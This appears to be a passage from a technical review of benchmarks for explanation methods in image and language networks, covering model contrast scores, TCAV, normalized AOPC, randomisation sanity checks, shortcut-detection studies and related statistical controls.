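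Schrouff and colleagues found this error when they tested TCAV on the BAM data and on simple pictures of red or green bars that were either horizontal or vertical. One network learned to recognise the bars' orientation with 100% accuracy on test images. Colour was independent of orientation, yet TCAV indicated that colour had a significant effect in two of the network's three layers. For irrelevant concepts in both datasets, the score was usually close to 0 or 1 rather than 0.5, and it could switch between them when the researchers resampled the example images that define the concept. The average over many such runs might be near 0.5 even if every run was wrong.

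Yang and Kim's procedure may make this worse. They calculate a TCAV score at several layers, drop the layers that fail a significance test, and average the rest. In Kim and colleagues' version of the test, a concept passes if its scores over many runs differ reliably from 0.5. But 0.5 is the correct score for a dog in the scene network, so the test would discard correct results and keep misleading ones. According to Schrouff and colleagues, the released code instead compares the scores with those of random directions, which would probably have a similar effect. Averaging over layers is also doubtful, because *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that the vectors for one concept can be inconsistent from layer to layer. In the network that recognised orientation, the colour concept had a positive influence in the first two layers and a negative one in the third.

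When Yang and Kim replaced the dog direction with random ones, the TCAV contrast between the two networks was −0.3. Random directions should show no contrast on average, so this suggests that chance can move the result by a few tenths. A TCAV contrast of that size isn't strong evidence by itself.

Schrouff and colleagues, who include Kim, propose a fix that accounts for the size of the effect. They apply the idea of integrated gradients to the concept's direction to estimate how much of the change in the output from a baseline is due to the concept, then average the result over images. With this change, irrelevant concepts consistently scored close to 0 and relevant ones scored above 0, so a positive MCS again has its intended meaning.

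But the size of the new score depends on how well the examples define the concept. On the pictures of bars, the MCS fell from 45% to 15% when the researchers reduced the number of example images from 30 times the number of dimensions in the layer to a tenth of that number, without changing the attribution formula. On BAM, adding flipped and recoloured copies of the example images raised the score for most layers.

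### What a difference between two networks leaves out

A low MCS means that a method gives the object similar scores in both networks, but it does not show which score is wrong. The MCS is zero when both scores are 0.90, which is a false positive in the scene network, and also when both are 0.02, which probably means the method missed the object in the object network. Yang and Kim could tell that guided backpropagation was producing false positives because they saw the dog's edges in all of its maps.

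Averaging also hides variation between images. An MCS of 0.30 could mean that the object scored 0.30 higher in the object network on every image, or that it scored 0.80 higher on half the images and 0.20 lower on the other half. In the second case, the method got the direction wrong half the time. Counting the images with a positive contrast, as IDR does for its own comparison, would distinguish the two cases.

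A larger contrast isn't always better either. If we know only that the dog matters more to one network than to another, the correct difference is positive but of unknown size. For the networks with dogs in eight and ten scene classes, the accuracy losses give no reason to expect any difference, so a method with a high relative score for that pair would be suspect.

The score also requires two networks that someone has checked for reliance on the object, and a developer with one trained model has no such pair. Among the limitations of earlier benchmarks, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list BAM's use of comparisons between models instead of a measure that applies to a single model. A developer would have to choose a method by its results on BAM's networks and hope that those results apply to their own model.

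### A popular score with the same problem

Comparing scores across models has caused trouble well beyond BAM. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a deletion test that is common in research on language. The test removes the $N$ features of an input one by one in a chosen order and averages the drop in the output:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ features})\big].$$

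If the features with the highest attributions go first, the result is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. If the lowest go first, it is called sufficiency, and lower is better. The researchers calculated the range of possible scores for four small models, each with four features that all equal 1:

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
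| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ OR } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ AND } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

In the first model, removing the features from most to least important lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, which averages 0.75. The second model relies mostly on one feature, so its output falls sooner and the average is 0.90. Both explanations are exactly right, but comparing their scores would suggest that the second model is easier to explain faithfully. The difference is more extreme in the last two rows. With OR, removing $x_1$ has no effect until $x_2$ is also removed, whereas with AND, removing either one is enough. As a result, the worst possible order for the AND model scores higher than the best possible order for the OR model.

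Trained language models differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is near the maximum for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared AOPC across models. Some of these studies used the comparison to argue that a new training technique makes models easier to explain.

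Their remedy is to place each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

A perfect order now scores 1 on comprehensiveness for every model. A raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for the first small model and 0.64 for the second.

Normalising changed the order of the models much more than the order of the attribution methods within a model. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that the order stayed the same. The correlation was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods for comprehensiveness on news articles, and 0.47 and 0.97 for sufficiency on long Yelp reviews. For sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the models kept exactly the same order and the methods did not (0.86), although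 the researchers describe the pattern as consistent across all five datasets.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Trying every order was practical only for texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts, the researchers built the order one word at a time and kept only the most promising partial orders, usually five. This took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The news articles needed 1,000 partial orders instead of five for the limits to stabilize. NAOPC is still a deletion test, so it has the usual problem of giving the model unfamiliar inputs.

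The remedy doesn't apply directly to MCS, which involves no deletion. But MCS makes the same mistake of comparing numbers from different models as if they were on the same scale. Putting each map's score on a known scale before comparing the networks would partly address this.

### Other ways to measure the contrast

The table gives results for methods A and B under four alternatives, assuming that the object covers a fifth of the image. In cells with two values, the first is for the object network and the second is for the scene network.

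| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference (MCS) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 6 |
| Difference divided by sum | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Rank of the object against the scene | 1st, 1st | 1st, 2nd |
| Object's share of all attribution | 43%, 33% | 60%, 6% |

All four favour B. The ratio does so because it ignores overall brightness, but scores of 0.0006 and 0.0001 would give an equally high ratio, although neither would be visible on a map. The ratio is also undefined for the best methods if they score zero in the scene network, because that score is the denominator.

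Dividing the difference by the sum keeps the result between −1 and 1 when scores can't be negative. The result ranks methods in the same order as the ratio, so it also doesn't reflect how large the scores are. Any method that gives the object exactly zero in the scene network gets the maximum of 1, whether its score in the object network is 0.9 or 0.0001.

Both measures favour B, but they don't detect what is wrong with A because neither uses the scene's scores. If A's score for the object in the scene network fell from 0.60 to 0.31, A's ratio would nearly double to 2.9, but the object would still outrank the scene. Rescaling each map separately also distorts both measures. In the earlier window example, the ratio would be 2.5 even though the object's raw score never changed.

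Ranking the object against the scene detects A's false positive, and rescaling can't affect the result. But ranking discards all information about size. A would get the same result whether the object scored 0.30 or 0.01 above the scene, and the measure would miss a gradual decline in the dog's importance unless the order switched. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes a score that uses both the order of the pixels and the size of their attributions, and reports that it is more sensitive to changes in the attributions than existing metrics.

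Ranking individual pixels instead of regions would bring back the problem with sparse maps. If B gives every pixel either 0 or 1, most object pixels and most scene pixels are tied at zero. The AUROC for object pixels against scene pixels is 0.525 in the object network and 0.485 in the scene network. Both values are on the correct side of 0.5, but the contrast is only 0.04.

The object's share of the attribution keeps some information about the size of the attributions, and it lies between 0 and 100% for every map with any positive attribution. In the scene network, A puts 33% on the object, more than the 20% of a uniform map, and B puts 6%. But the share still depends on the object's size and can't distinguish a faint map from a bright one. It also depends on the rest of the image, so a method could lower the object's share by adding noise to the scene. Reporting the share for each network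 alongside the difference would at least show readers whether a method with high contrast also has a false positive like A's.

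## Comparing explanations from clean, altered and randomised models

The model contrast score compares two trained networks. An older kind of test compares a trained network with a copy whose weights are random numbers. Researchers run the attribution method on both. If the two maps are the same, they can't depend on what the network learned, so nobody could use them to find a fault in the network.

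### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised a trained network's layers in two ways. In one, they randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input and compared the saliency map with the original after each step. In the other, they randomised one layer and left the rest unchanged. They also ran a test on the training data, in which they shuffled the labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

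The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed a lot, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised, and nor did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. The researchers concluded that these last two methods are no use for debugging a model.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, whether randomising a model's weights appears to change the maps depends on how one measures similarity. In the maps for one photograph, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was also high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

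A simple case shows how both results can be true. Suppose four-fifths of an image is black, stored as zero, as in many pictures of handwritten digits. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero in any network. If two unrelated networks give the remaining pixels random scores, the rank correlation between their maps is 0.98 when signs are ignored, because the black pixels tie for last place in both. When signs are kept, the correlation is zero, because the black pixels are in the middle of both rankings.

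Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. Under the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows, Grad-CAM's maps of ImageNet photographs stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also got different results from different measures when it ran the cumulative test on a new image classifier. It found more similarity with Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, than with rank correlation.

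### When the correct map shouldn't change

A saliency map that stays the same after a network's weights are randomised is a mistake only if the correct explanation changed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network can also respond to the digit, so the correct maps for the trained and random networks may look similar. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of this problem, since many show one centred object.

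In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over every task $t$ that an image $x$ could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Let $S(x; M_t)$ be the map for an input $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and let $S(x; M')$ be the map from a random network. An ordinary picture of a digit could be an input for the usual task of naming the digit or for an invented task of detecting whether someone has deleted the bottom half. With guided backpropagation, $S(x; M_t)$ is nearly the same as $S(x; M')$ for the first task but clearly different for the second.

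Another experiment used images made to contain two objects. In one set, a network had to name the object from one group of classes (such as espresso) and ignore the object from another group (such as baboon). Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network and both objects in a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient on these tasks.

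The evidence consists of example maps rather than similarity scores, and it covers only two methods. It shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but it doesn't fully resolve the concern raised by the 2018 results. A trained network and a random one compute very different functions of a photograph, so it would be surprising if correct explanations of both were almost identical.

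The test with shuffled labels has a similar weakness. A network that has memorised a random label for each picture of a digit has to tell the pictures apart. It must still use the strokes to do this, so a correct map would highlight them too.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) examines tests that randomise a network's layers from the top down. Much of the original computation survives the first steps because the lower layers are unchanged. Suppose the last layer adds two signals, $v_1 a_1 + v_2 a_2$, where $a_1 = 10$ comes from a dog's head and $a_2 = 0.1$ comes from the grass. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are drawn at random from the same normal distribution, the head still contributes more than the grass over 99% of the time. A correct map of the altered network should therefore still highlight the head, and a method whose map changed completely would be wrong.

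A method that returned new random numbers for every network would pass any of these tests, whatever the order, so passing is weak evidence for a method. Failing is evidence against a method only if the correct map should have changed. Yona and Greenfeld suggest using tasks with known answers instead.

### X-rays with a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared networks that rely on a planted shortcut with networks that don't. The tasks were judging a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming dog breeds. In the bone-age task, for example, they added a hospital tag to every training image in the "pre-puberty" class. The other two shortcuts were a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

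They checked each network before using it. They took shortcut-free images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and measured what share of predictions switched to the class it marked. They call a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal, or clean, if fewer than 10% switched for every class and each of the three shortcuts. This check is stricter than looking for a drop in accuracy, because it shows that the shortcut alone can change the prediction.

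The researchers then compared pairs of maps using SSIM. They treated values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Map | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | Spurious network, image with the shortcut | The shortcut alone |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Spurious network, ordinary image | Clean network, ordinary image |
| False alarm (FAM) | Clean network, image with the shortcut | Spurious network, image with the shortcut |
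| False alarm against ground truth (FAM-GT) | Clean network, image with the shortcut | The shortcut alone |

A high K-SSD is good, while high values of CCM, FAM and FAM-GT are bad. A high CCM means that someone with only ordinary images would get no warning. FAM resembles an inverted model contrast score, since a high value means that the two networks' maps barely differ. FAM-GT also checks the clean network's map by itself, which the contrast score does not do.

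| Task and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, tag: K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, tag: CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Bone age, tag: FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Bone age, tag: FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, tag: K-SSD | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, tag: FAM-GT | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
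| Bone age, blur: K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Guided backpropagation was the best method at highlighting a tag that the network used, but it was also the most prone to highlighting a tag that the network didn't use. All four methods made this error to some degree. In the dog task, the gradient's map for the clean network matched the tag slightly better than its map for the spurious network (0.76 against 0.71), so an analyst couldn't tell from a bright tag which kind of network had produced the map.

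The blur results suggest that the methods missed the shortcut rather than raising false alarms. K-SSD was about 0.2, so none of the methods showed that the network relied on the background. FAM was still around 0.5, but two maps can be similar because neither highlights the shortcut, in which case nobody would suspect the clean network of using it. The blur figures need some caution because another appendix table, whose labels the paper doesn't define, gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the K-SSD comparison on the same task.

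Adebayo and colleagues note that FAM is usually higher than CCM, and infer that the methods produce false positives more readily than they reveal a bad model. This doesn't quite follow, because two clean networks that start from different random weights also produce different maps, and a CCM of 0.37 could be normal for such a pair. Without measuring that baseline, it is hard to say whether any of these differences would alert an analyst to a bad model.

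TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur, and it gave fewer false positives. The third type of explanation, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction, also revealed the shortcuts, but only if the user started from a test image that contained one. All three types worked best for people who already knew what to look for.

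### What people did with the explanations

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed networks from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants knew that the network might rely on a shortcut. Each saw one type of explanation or, in the control group, only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

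| Explanation | Clean network, not warned | Clean network, warned | Spurious network, not warned | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The spurious network's median rating fell below the midpoint only among people who had both a warning and TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other explanations were ineffective. They are right if explanations are judged by whether people reject a bad model, a standard a hospital would care about.

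The ratings do contain a weaker signal. People who were given no warning rated the spurious network 4 if they saw no explanation and 3 if they saw SmoothGrad or TCAV, while the clean network got a 4 in all three groups. The paper marks these lower ratings as statistically significant. The explanations seem to have made people less confident in the spurious network without helping them see what was wrong with it. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both networks, so they did not help people choose between the two.

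### Training a classifier to read the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information people can't see. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without one, all from different starting weights. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it, using explanations from 70 networks of each kind. They tested it on new images and the remaining 60 networks. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score (EDS), so a score of 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

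The theory behind this comes from information theory. For a perfect classifier, the average loss in bits would be

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{spurious}}, P_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

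Using many networks supplies the comparison missing from the earlier study. Chance differences between training runs can't raise the score much, because the classifier has to classify networks that weren't in its training data. The score also has a clear baseline, which the SSIM measures lack. To show this, Cardozo and colleagues made artificial heatmaps for a network that relies on a stripe. Ideal heatmaps got an EDS of 0.82 and pure noise got 0.51, while their K-SSD scores were 1.00 and 0.965.

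That last figure conflicts with the earlier study, in which two random images had an SSIM below 0.001. The scale of the maps probably explains the difference, because SSIM includes constants that make any two faint images score as similar. Whatever the cause, an SSIM value means little without the value for noise on the same scale to compare it with.

The table gives the scores for real explanations on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes. For each type of explanation, the first column covers all images, and the second covers only images that lack the shortcut and belong to classes it never marked.

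| Shortcut | Heatmaps: all | Heatmaps: unmarked | Influential images: all | Influential images: unmarked | Concepts: all | Concepts: unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

These scores support the claim that explanations carry information about a shortcut, even when the image doesn't contain it, but they don't show that explanations can be used to find unknown shortcuts. The classifier learned from 140 networks already labelled as spurious or clean, and the spurious ones all relied on the shortcut it was later tested on. An analyst with one suspect network has no such collection. The researchers also say that people often can't perceive the information.

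A high EDS doesn't show that an explanation is correct. Suppose a method highlighted the stripe only for networks that ignore it, and the shape only for networks that rely on the stripe. Every map would be wrong, but the classifier would still separate the two kinds of network perfectly.

Something like this may affect the real scores. On unmarked images, the ideal heatmaps are the same for both kinds of network, and they scored 0.49. Real heatmaps scored up to 0.69 on these images, and influential images scored up to 0.86, so the classifier was using differences that the ideal explanations don't contain. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since a network could treat a missing stripe as evidence for another class. Others could be side effects of training on different images.

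### The watermark study's three kinds of network

Clark and colleagues compared networks trained on images of cats and dogs in which a watermark was a clue, a distraction or absent. They described in advance the results they would expect from each possible cause of a high score.

If the attribution methods respond to useful information, the watermarked area should score highest for the networks that learned to use the watermark as a clue. Its score should be about as high when the watermark is missing, because the watermark's position is fixed and its absence is just as informative. If the methods respond to suppressor variables, the area should score higher for the distraction networks than for those trained without watermarks. If they respond to novelty, it should score high only for the networks trained without watermarks. If they respond to visual prominence, it should score high for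 all three kinds of network whenever the watermark is present.

The last prediction fitted the results best. For all three kinds of network, the area's importance fell to roughly average when the watermark was missing. Moving the watermark around the image made no important difference. The table shows the percentage of variation in the area's relative importance explained by two factors: whether the test image had a watermark, and how the researchers trained the network.

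| Method | All three kinds: watermark present | All three kinds: training | Clue or distraction only: watermark present | Clue or distraction only: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 31 | 61 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 11 | 70 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 10 | 68 | 2 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 8 | 70 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 15 | 67 | 3 |

The study's headline contrast, 45 to 67% for the watermark's presence against 2 to 3% for training, combines figures from two different comparisons. The first range comes from comparing all three kinds of network, where training explains 8 to 31% and, for deconvolution, matters almost as much as the watermark's presence. The second comes from comparing only the clue and distraction networks, where the watermark's presence explains 61 to 70%, so the contrast within that comparison is even larger than the headline one.

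But those small percentages are shares of the total variation, most of which comes from the difference between images with and without a watermark. That difference doesn't arise when an analyst compares two networks on one image, and without it, training explains roughly 5 to 10% of the remaining variation. All five methods correctly assigned the watermark slightly more importance in the clue networks. If the scores followed a bell curve, though, an effect of this size would let someone identify the right kind of network from one image only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The 60% figure is probably too high, because the researchers averaged the scores over five networks.

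The bigger difference in the first half of the table comes from the networks trained without watermarks, where the watermark received the most importance. Their accuracy suggests that this is not a clear false positive, although it looks like one. The table shows AUROC on the three versions of the test images.

| Role of the watermark in training | Tested as a clue | Tested as a distraction | Tested without watermarks |
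|---|---|---|---|
| Clue | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Distraction | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks affected their output. They also did worse when most of the watermarks were on dogs than when dogs and cats had them equally often, although half of the images had one in both cases. If the watermark had only hidden part of the animal, the split between dogs and cats should have made little difference. The watermark seems to have made the networks more likely to answer "cat". The gap was small and varied between networks, but it means that a map highlighting the watermark may show something real by the model standard.

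The distraction networks are a cleaner negative case. Their AUROC was the same to two decimal places on all three test sets, so the watermark had little overall effect on how well they separated the classes. The networks could still have used some watermarked pixels as suppressors. AUROC can't rule this out, because it summarises how a network ranks many images and doesn't measure how much the watermark changes the output for each one. A more direct test would be to add the watermark to each photograph and measure the change in output, as in the check on the X-ray networks.

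The paper's title, which says that informativeness does not drive explanations, is therefore broader than the evidence. The study covers only one type of small image network and uses the methods at their default settings. It is also unknown how many of the highlighted watermarks were false positives.

### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. They had tested so many regions that some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix, because its methods often find convincing structure in networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove these findings when the effect is large compared with chance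 but no larger than in a random network.

The proposed remedy turns weight randomisation into a statistical test. A researcher chooses a score $T$ for how well an explanation fits, calculates it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a researcher can reach the usual threshold of 0.05 without much computation.

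The paper's main examples are probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. The first predicted whether a film review was positive from the activity of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network scrambles a review's words but doesn't erase them, so a probe can still detect the ones that reveal the sentiment.

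For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. In the third example, a probe predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the model's representation of its name before any layer had processed it, explaining about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, but training had added much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

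If a test of this kind fails, finding the information in the trained network isn't evidence of learning, though the network may still contain it. A random network that keeps its original word representations is a tougher comparison than one with everything randomised.

Another limit is that the test can't measure how accurate an attribution method is, because a random network also has a correct explanation. It can only show whether a finding depends on training. The paper suggests that $T$ could measure how well the attributions match the actual effects of changing the input. For a linear model, gradient times input exactly matches the effect of setting each feature to zero, whatever the weights. It would therefore score perfectly on both the trained model and the random ones, and $\hat p$ would be 1.

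*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found apparently interpretable features. Those features may accurately describe patterns in the text that a random network passes along. If so, finding readable features in a trained model is not evidence that the model computes anything with them.

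### Repeated training and random dictionaries

A random network is a weak baseline for measuring what a particular stage of training changed. A second run of the same training is often a better one. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to record which features in two layers of a small language model were active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. Fine-tuning the model on example answers moved this set by a distance of 0.057 to 0.061, where 0 means identical sets and 1 means no links in common. Two runs that differed only in their random seed were already 0.034 to 0.038 apart.

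The effect of fine-tuning is therefore real, but more than half of the distance is noise that could be mistaken for an effect. Training on preferences between answers, for the same number of steps, moved the links by 0.032 to 0.036, about as far as its own repeated runs were from each other. Someone who compared one model before and after that training would have found a difference, but could not have known that a repeat would produce a different one.

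Repeated runs give limited statistical support because each one requires training a model. Chen and colleagues prove that if the original model counts as one more run under the null hypothesis, $k$ runs can't guarantee a p-value below $1/(k+1)$, however large the effect. With four runs, the limit is 0.2. The same formula applies to random networks, but twenty sets of random weights take almost no compute to generate, unlike twenty fine-tuned models.

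The original model is also a necessary comparison. Before reinforcement learning, the top 1% of active features in its graph already received 42.7% of the links' total weight. Without this baseline, the very large share in the trained model's graph could be mistaken for a sign of that training.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the SAE with a random dictionary of untrained feature directions, a control they credit to Korznikov and colleagues. The effect of fine-tuning, judged against the variation among a group of reinforcement-learning runs, showed up with both the random dictionary and the trained one. This makes the change in the model more credible, since it doesn't depend on one SAE, but it also means that detecting the change is no evidence that the SAE has found the features the model uses.

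## Ranking methods fairly and testing whether the ranking transfers

Benchmarks usually rank attribution methods, and people use the ranking to choose a method for their own networks. This makes sense only if the ranking reflects the methods rather than how the researcher ran them, and if it holds for other networks and data. Even within BAM, the ranking depends on whether one uses MCS, IDR or IIR.

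### Explaining the same part of the network

Grad-CAM normally explains only the last steps of a network, starting from a layer that has already turned pixels into visual patterns. Integrated gradients normally starts from the pixels and has to account for every layer. In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, argued that this gives Grad-CAM an easier job. To compare methods on equal terms, they split each network into two functions,

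$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big),$$

and asked every method to explain only $f_{\text{explain}}$, treating the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ as its input. Moving the split let them test each method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

The test images were 2 × 2 grids of photographs, each showing a different class that the network had recognised with at least 99% confidence. A method's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the class being explained, so a uniform map gets 0.25. When applied at the input pixels, the gradient-based methods produced noisy maps that barely reflected the grid. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM, so the choice of layer explains much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead.

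A developer who wants to know which pixels mattered still needs an explanation of the whole network. Enlarging a map of the last layer to the size of the image doesn't reliably identify those pixels, because each cell usually depends on a much wider area than the pixels directly beneath it.

### Photographs that cannot affect the output

The ordinary grid has no firm ground truth, because the network processes all four photographs at once. If two of them show different breeds of dog, the features of one dog can raise the score for the other breed, so a map that highlights both may be right. Rao and colleagues built the DiFull benchmark to avoid this problem. It passes each photograph through the network separately and gives each one its own classifier. The other three photographs cannot affect that classifier's score, so any attribution they receive is a false positive by the model standard.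 Two opposite corners show the same class. This helps detect methods that highlight anything resembling that class.

Grad-CAM failed this test by highlighting both copies of the dog. Suppose one of the network's pattern detectors has an activity of 1 on both dogs. The gradient is 4 at the connected dog and 0 in the other three photographs, so it averages 1 over the grid. Grad-CAM multiplies the activity by this average and gives both dogs a score of 1. Multiplying the activity by the local gradient would give the connected dog a score of 4 and the other dog a score of 0.

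On DiFull, the gradient-based methods were nearly perfect at every layer and beat Grad-CAM, which had scored higher on the ordinary grid when each method explained its usual layer. But the gradient of a network's output is always exactly zero for pixels it isn't connected to, even if the weights are random, so a near-perfect DiFull score is little evidence that a gradient map is useful. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, DiFull also doesn't test whether the attribution inside the right photograph is correct.

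### Resolution and blurring

Coarse maps have an advantage on large targets and a disadvantage on small ones. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used chest X-rays in which doctors had marked air around a collapsed lung. The marked region averaged 709 of the image's 50,176 pixels. In the convolutional networks they tested, Grad-CAM's map has 7 × 7 cells, each covering 1,024 pixels. Even a single, perfectly placed cell could have at most 69% of its area inside a region of average size.

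A researcher could make the comparison fairer by averaging the finer maps over the same 49 cells, but this also removes noise from them. Rao and colleagues found that blurring alone can change a ranking. When they applied a blur 257 pixels wide on VGG11, integrated gradients at the pixels outscored Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blur did little harm because each target was a whole photograph, 224 pixels across, but it would have erased a collapsed lung about 27 pixels across.

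Blurring also improved gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the activity between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentring scrambles the signs of the contributions, so averaging nearby pixels no longer separates positive from negative scores. A setting that improves a method on one network may therefore not help on another.

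Researchers who choose such settings using the known answers should do so for every method, on images excluded from the final test. They should also report results at the default settings.

### Positive, negative and absolute scores

Some methods give negative scores to features that count against a class, while others give only positive scores. Researchers can keep the signs, discard the negative scores or take absolute values, and each choice suits different methods.

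Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, examined this using the Focus score, an earlier measure based on mosaics of four photographs. Two of the photographs show the target class and two show other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the target class, which makes it a form of precision. Fresz and colleagues added measures that also use negative scores. Their false positive rate is

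$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{\text{positive attribution on other classes}}{\text{positive attribution on other classes} + |\text{negative attribution on other classes}|}.$$

Suppose two methods each put 80 units of positive attribution on the cats in a mosaic and 20 on the cars, when the target is "cat". Both have a precision of 0.80. If the first also puts 80 units of negative attribution on the cars, its false positive rate is 0.20. If the second puts only 4 there, its rate is 0.83. A method that never gives negative scores would have a rate of 1 even if it rarely highlighted a car, so Fresz and colleagues calculated the new measures only for methods that can produce negative scores.

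B-cos networks, which are built to generate their own maps, had the same problem. They had high precision but produced hardly any negative scores, so their false positive rate was close to 1. No method did well on every measure. On mosaics drawn from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the best average false positive rate for ResNet50 was above 0.4.

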